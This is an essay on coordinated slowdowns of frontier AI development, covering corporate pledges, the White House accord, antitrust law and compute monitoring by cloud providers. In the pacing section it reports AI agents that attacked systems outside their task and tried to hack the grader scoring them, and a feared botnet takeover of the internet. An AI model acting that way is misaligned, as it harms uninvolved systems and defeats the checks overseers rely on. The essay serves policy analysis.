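A developer that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful one, so some companies have promised or proposed to slow down together. For example, OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. OpenAI said it feared a race in the last stage of AGI development, with no time for adequate precautions.

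### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements but suggested a typical trigger, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". It would presumably make that estimate itself, and would also judge whether the other project deserved its help. A company that wanted to keep going could easily decide that its rival was too careless or too far from AGI. In a close race it could keep going without deciding either, because the promise applies only if the rival is going to reach AGI first. Anthropic's best model led OpenAI's by one point on Artificial Analysis's index in October 2026, which is too small a lead to show which company will get there first.

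The promise still appears to be in force. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes it from the charter on OpenAI's website. OpenAI does not seem to have withdrawn it since, or to have said that any rival has met the conditions.

OpenAI wrote the charter a year before Microsoft first invested, and the rights it has since given its partners make the promise harder to keep. OpenAI has agreed to buy about $388 billion of cloud services from Microsoft and Amazon, and might still owe much of that after it stopped competing. If the suppliers agreed, it could pass the capacity to the project it was assisting. Microsoft also has a licence to OpenAI's models through 2032. If OpenAI's researchers helped Anthropic build AGI, Anthropic would want to be sure Microsoft had no claim on the result.

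Some investors would lose much more than others. Microsoft owns a large part of OpenAI and has put far less into Anthropic, so it would have strong reason to object. Amazon has much more at stake in Anthropic, so it might even gain. OpenAI's directors may weigh the public interest against these losses, because its for-profit arm is now a public benefit corporation. But they would have to give up an enormous business based on a forecast about a competitor.

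### The proposal to pace the frontier

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reports that by June 2026, Anthropic had written that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. In September, its chief executive turned this into a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Developers would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

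In 2023, Amodei thought that calls for a pause made little sense because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He has changed his mind for two reasons. AI has been speeding up the development of its own successors since about the summer of 2026, and in the incident involving Hugging Face, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack into the grader that scored them. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He believes that even an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

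His plan has three steps:

| Step | What it involves | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with access like an employee's check safety practices, report incidents and help to assess models and training | Each developer; Anthropic has committed to this alone |
| Coordination among democracies | Common safety standards and limits on the rate of "unchecked AI progress" | Developers together, with government support |
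| Global coordination | Agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify them | Governments |

Anthropic told investors much the same. As Mowshowitz reads its prospectus, the evaluators are the only measure the company promises regardless of what rivals do. The law doesn't force this position on Anthropic, because it is also a public benefit corporation and its directors could probably defend a slowdown in court. But they don't want to slow down while rivals continue. The company dropped its earlier promise to pause for the same reason.

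Embedded evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). They could tell other developers or the public if a company broke a promise, but they could not stop the company from breaking it. They would also have no promise about speed to check until developers agree on a limit.

Other company heads quickly supported Amodei. Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. Fudenberg and Koh also name Musk and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis as supporters. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. This request is more modest than a slowdown, and it is sensible because nobody can enforce a limit without a way to measure compliance.

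The international step will be the hardest. Amodei thinks governments could most easily agree to ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Joint testing of models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He compares such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side with a deterrent. In his view, a country that slowed from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would lose little of its strategic advantage.

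#### Whether pacing protects the leaders

Critics suspect that the leading companies want the government to protect them from competition. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". The Trump administration dismissed it as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

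Amodei writes in his essay that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Keeping that advantage would appeal to the companies whose agreement he needs, but smaller competitors would fear it.

How much a limit protects the leaders depends on how it works. Suppose the leader scores 100 on some measure of capability and a follower scores 80. If a rule let each developer improve by 10% a year, the follower would stay 20% behind while the rule lasted. If the rule instead set a ceiling of 110 for everyone, the follower could catch up within the year. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that pace each other behave as they would under a ceiling, with the leader holding back near the safety threshold while the follower hurries to catch up. A ceiling would help Microsoft, which is about a generation behind OpenAI, whereas equal growth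 rates would keep it behind. The critics' suspicion is therefore a good reason to examine a limit's design, but it doesn't show that every limit would be a ruse.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a one-page document that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, explained them in The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026), and Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) has a similar list. Between them, the layers appear to be:

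- internal controls on the AI systems
- internal monitoring and risk reviews to detect problems
- audits and evaluations by outsiders
- an independent review of the auditors' reports by each company's board

President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it is voluntary. Gan points out that it sets no penalties and no limit on how fast the companies develop AI. Gan expects the audits to reduce risk if they lead to better safety work, but not to slow the race, because each company still gains as much from speeding up as it did before.

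Gan's paper also describes a stronger arrangement from the AI Futures Project's worked example. Outside assessors estimate the risk from each company's work, and the government caps that risk. In the example, this lowers the assumed probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. The main difference from the accord is that a bad assessment would force a company to change course, whereas under the accord it goes to the board.

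An auditor's report might still help a board, because executives have a harder time hiding safety problems from directors who receive it directly than from those who hear only from management. On the day of the signing, as Basu notes, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

In the opinion article *Schellman CEO*, Avani Desai (2026) argues that the accord has a giant loophole and asks who will audit the AI auditors. Desai heads a firm that sells accredited AI audits, and the firm would benefit from stricter rules about who may do them. The question is still fair if developers pick and pay their own auditors.

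Amodei stressed that the accord was only "a start", and Zuckerberg also called it a start, while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, treated it as an achievement in itself and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text mentions future "laws or regulations" without describing any. At the end of November, OpenAI proposed shared safety checks before developers build more capable AI, but the six signatories do not appear to have announced any common limit on the speed of development.

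Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle did not sign the accord, nor did any Chinese developer. Google is therefore the only one of Anthropic's three large cloud partners to have accepted it, and none of OpenAI's three main suppliers has. The accord also doesn't cover Microsoft's superintelligence team or Amazon's own models. It isn't clear whether Microsoft and Amazon declined or the White House never asked them. Microsoft has its own safety framework, and the accord would have added little legal pressure to follow it. But a slowdown that left out the companies that didn't sign would give them a chance to catch up with or overtake those that slowed down.

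### When a joint slowdown breaks the law

Amodei writes that some kinds of coordination would be "legally challenging". The main obstacle in the United States is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. But they condemn a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, as illegal per se, without considering any justification. Felstead warns that a joint pause looks like an agreement to limit output, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

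Even under the rule of reason, a court might not accept safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". AI developers would have a better case than the engineers, especially if a pause followed a failed safety test and ended once the developer fixed the problem. Felstead thinks courts might be more sympathetic because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had never bought the product.

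The risk depends heavily on the form of the arrangement. Felstead's example is a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then pause work on similar models until the danger has been investigated and reduced to an agreed level.

| Who decides on the pause | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
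|---|---|
| Each developer, for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| An auditor with which each developer has a separate contract | Lower than for a formal agreement, but one developer's failed test still stops another's work |
| The developers, under a formal agreement with one another | High; a court might condemn it without hearing the reasons |
| The law | Mostly disappears, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

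A pause works best if developers have to notify each other, allow inspections and face consequences for cheating. But those terms are also the best evidence in court of an illegal agreement. The White House accord avoids most of this legal risk by not restricting output.

Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports on a suit, filed within weeks of Amodei's essay, alleging that the four companies coordinated to slow development and may have harmed paying subscribers. The plaintiffs will need better evidence than the executives' public statements, because executives can praise a proposal without agreeing to carry it out. If the plaintiffs win, they can collect three times their losses. For example, if 10 million subscribers paid $20 a month and a slowdown made the service worth 10% less, a year's harm would be $240 million and the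 damages $720 million. State attorneys general can also sue, even when the federal government chooses not to.

Fear of antitrust law may also discourage milder cooperation. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they tested only public ones. The International Center for Law & Economics relays a suggestion from Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, that antitrust concerns may rule out work on unreleased models. The companies' wish to keep their secrets could explain the restriction just as well. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an exemption before addressing safety. That is true of using evaluators and of precautions that each company chooses for itself, but a binding limit on everyone's speed would need one or the other.

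#### Exemptions and government roles

AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, Law360 reports. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) shows that the idea had some support in the Senate. The administration has been less receptive. In April, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division said he wanted America to be "a giant in the AI space" but warned companies about sharing information and collaborating unlawfully, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

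Regulators could help without an exemption. Until 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC had joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and in February 2026 they asked for comments on new ones. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked them to create safe harbours (descriptions of conduct they would treat as lawful) for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. Felstead wants the guidelines to explain when the rule of reason would apply to a pause. But guidelines don't bind the courts, and a private plaintiff could still sue.

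Other proposals are narrower. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* proposes cooperation on security, partly in response to Chinese developers' copying of American models. Hanley and Rao propose a structure for safety talks until the federal government takes the lead. As late as November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was asking contributors to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether existing law could already recognise genuine safety cooperation.

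A broad exemption seems the worst of these options because it would let the leading developers decide together when to release products, with nobody to stop them from using that power to protect their profits. A law that sets the limit itself would avoid this problem and would also bind Microsoft and Amazon whether or not they wanted to join. Felstead considers such a law the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

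### Whether cloud partners could enforce a limit

Whoever sets a limit also needs a way to check that it is followed. Cloud companies are an obvious choice to do this because they own the machines that OpenAI and Anthropic rent. They know how many chips each customer uses, for how long and with how much electricity, so they would notice a training run as large as the one for Microsoft's MAI-Base-2. They could also write a compute cap into their contracts, like the one that used to bind Microsoft.

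A cloud company has a harder time telling what the chips are being used for. Gan divides a developer's computing into serving customers, capability research and safety research, all of which can run on the same machines. Serving customers probably produces a recognisable pattern of traffic. Safety research can look like capability research from the outside because it often involves training models too. The cloud company could tell the two apart by reading the developer's code, but no developer would want to show its code to a competitor.

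The limit would also have to be very tight to make much difference. In Gan's model, halving the share of compute that developers spend on capability research, from 50% to 25%, lengthens the dangerous period only from 18 months to about 22. The effect is small because computing capacity keeps growing during the delay and because extra compute has diminishing returns. By Gan's formula, doubling the period to 36 months would require cutting the share to about 3.4%. If every developer then secretly used twice the permitted amount, the period would be about five months shorter. Inspectors would therefore have to detect misuse of only a few per cent of the machines, and the limit would slow research less each year as algorithms improved.

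No single cloud partner could enforce the limit alone. If only Amazon enforced it, Anthropic could serve customers on Amazon's chips and move its research to Google, Microsoft or SpaceX. OpenAI also has several suppliers. All the cloud companies would have to apply the same limit, but an agreement among competitors to refuse a customer could be an illegal boycott unless the law required them to refuse.

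The cloud companies also have money at stake. Amazon's investment in Anthropic would lose value if Amazon held Anthropic back while other developers continued. A limit on all developers would do less damage, and the cloud companies might not lose much revenue at first, since Anthropic owes its minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity. But a supplier that withheld computing power it had already sold would probably be breaking its contract and could lose the customer. The companies would first have to renegotiate their contracts, or lawmakers would have to override them.

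The cloud companies' own models create a worse conflict of interest. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX would police their competitors' research without anyone policing their own. They could interpret the rules strictly for a rival or use inspections to learn its plans. SpaceX, which owns Grok, has real power over how fast Anthropic can move because it has the right to end their contracts. There is also reason to doubt that the cloud companies would restrain themselves, since Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without waiting for the safety board it shared with OpenAI.

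Cloud companies would be more useful for providing evidence than for judging whether a training run is dangerous. They could send their usage records to independent evaluators, who would compare them with the developer's own. Suppose a developer reports using 80,000 chips to serve customers and 60,000 for research, but its cloud companies' records add up to 200,000. The evaluators would then ask what the 60,000 unreported chips were used for. The cloud companies wouldn't need to see the developer's code, and if every cloud company had to report, a developer couldn't avoid the check by switching to another one.

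This wouldn't work for developers that own their machines. Google, Meta and xAI have few or no outside cloud providers whose records could be checked against their own, and OpenAI and Anthropic are both moving towards data centres they control. Evaluators could compare those companies' figures with chip makers' sales records. Nvidia, which supplies most of the industry, has signed the accord, but Google designs its own chips, so evaluators would also need access to its factory orders and data centres.
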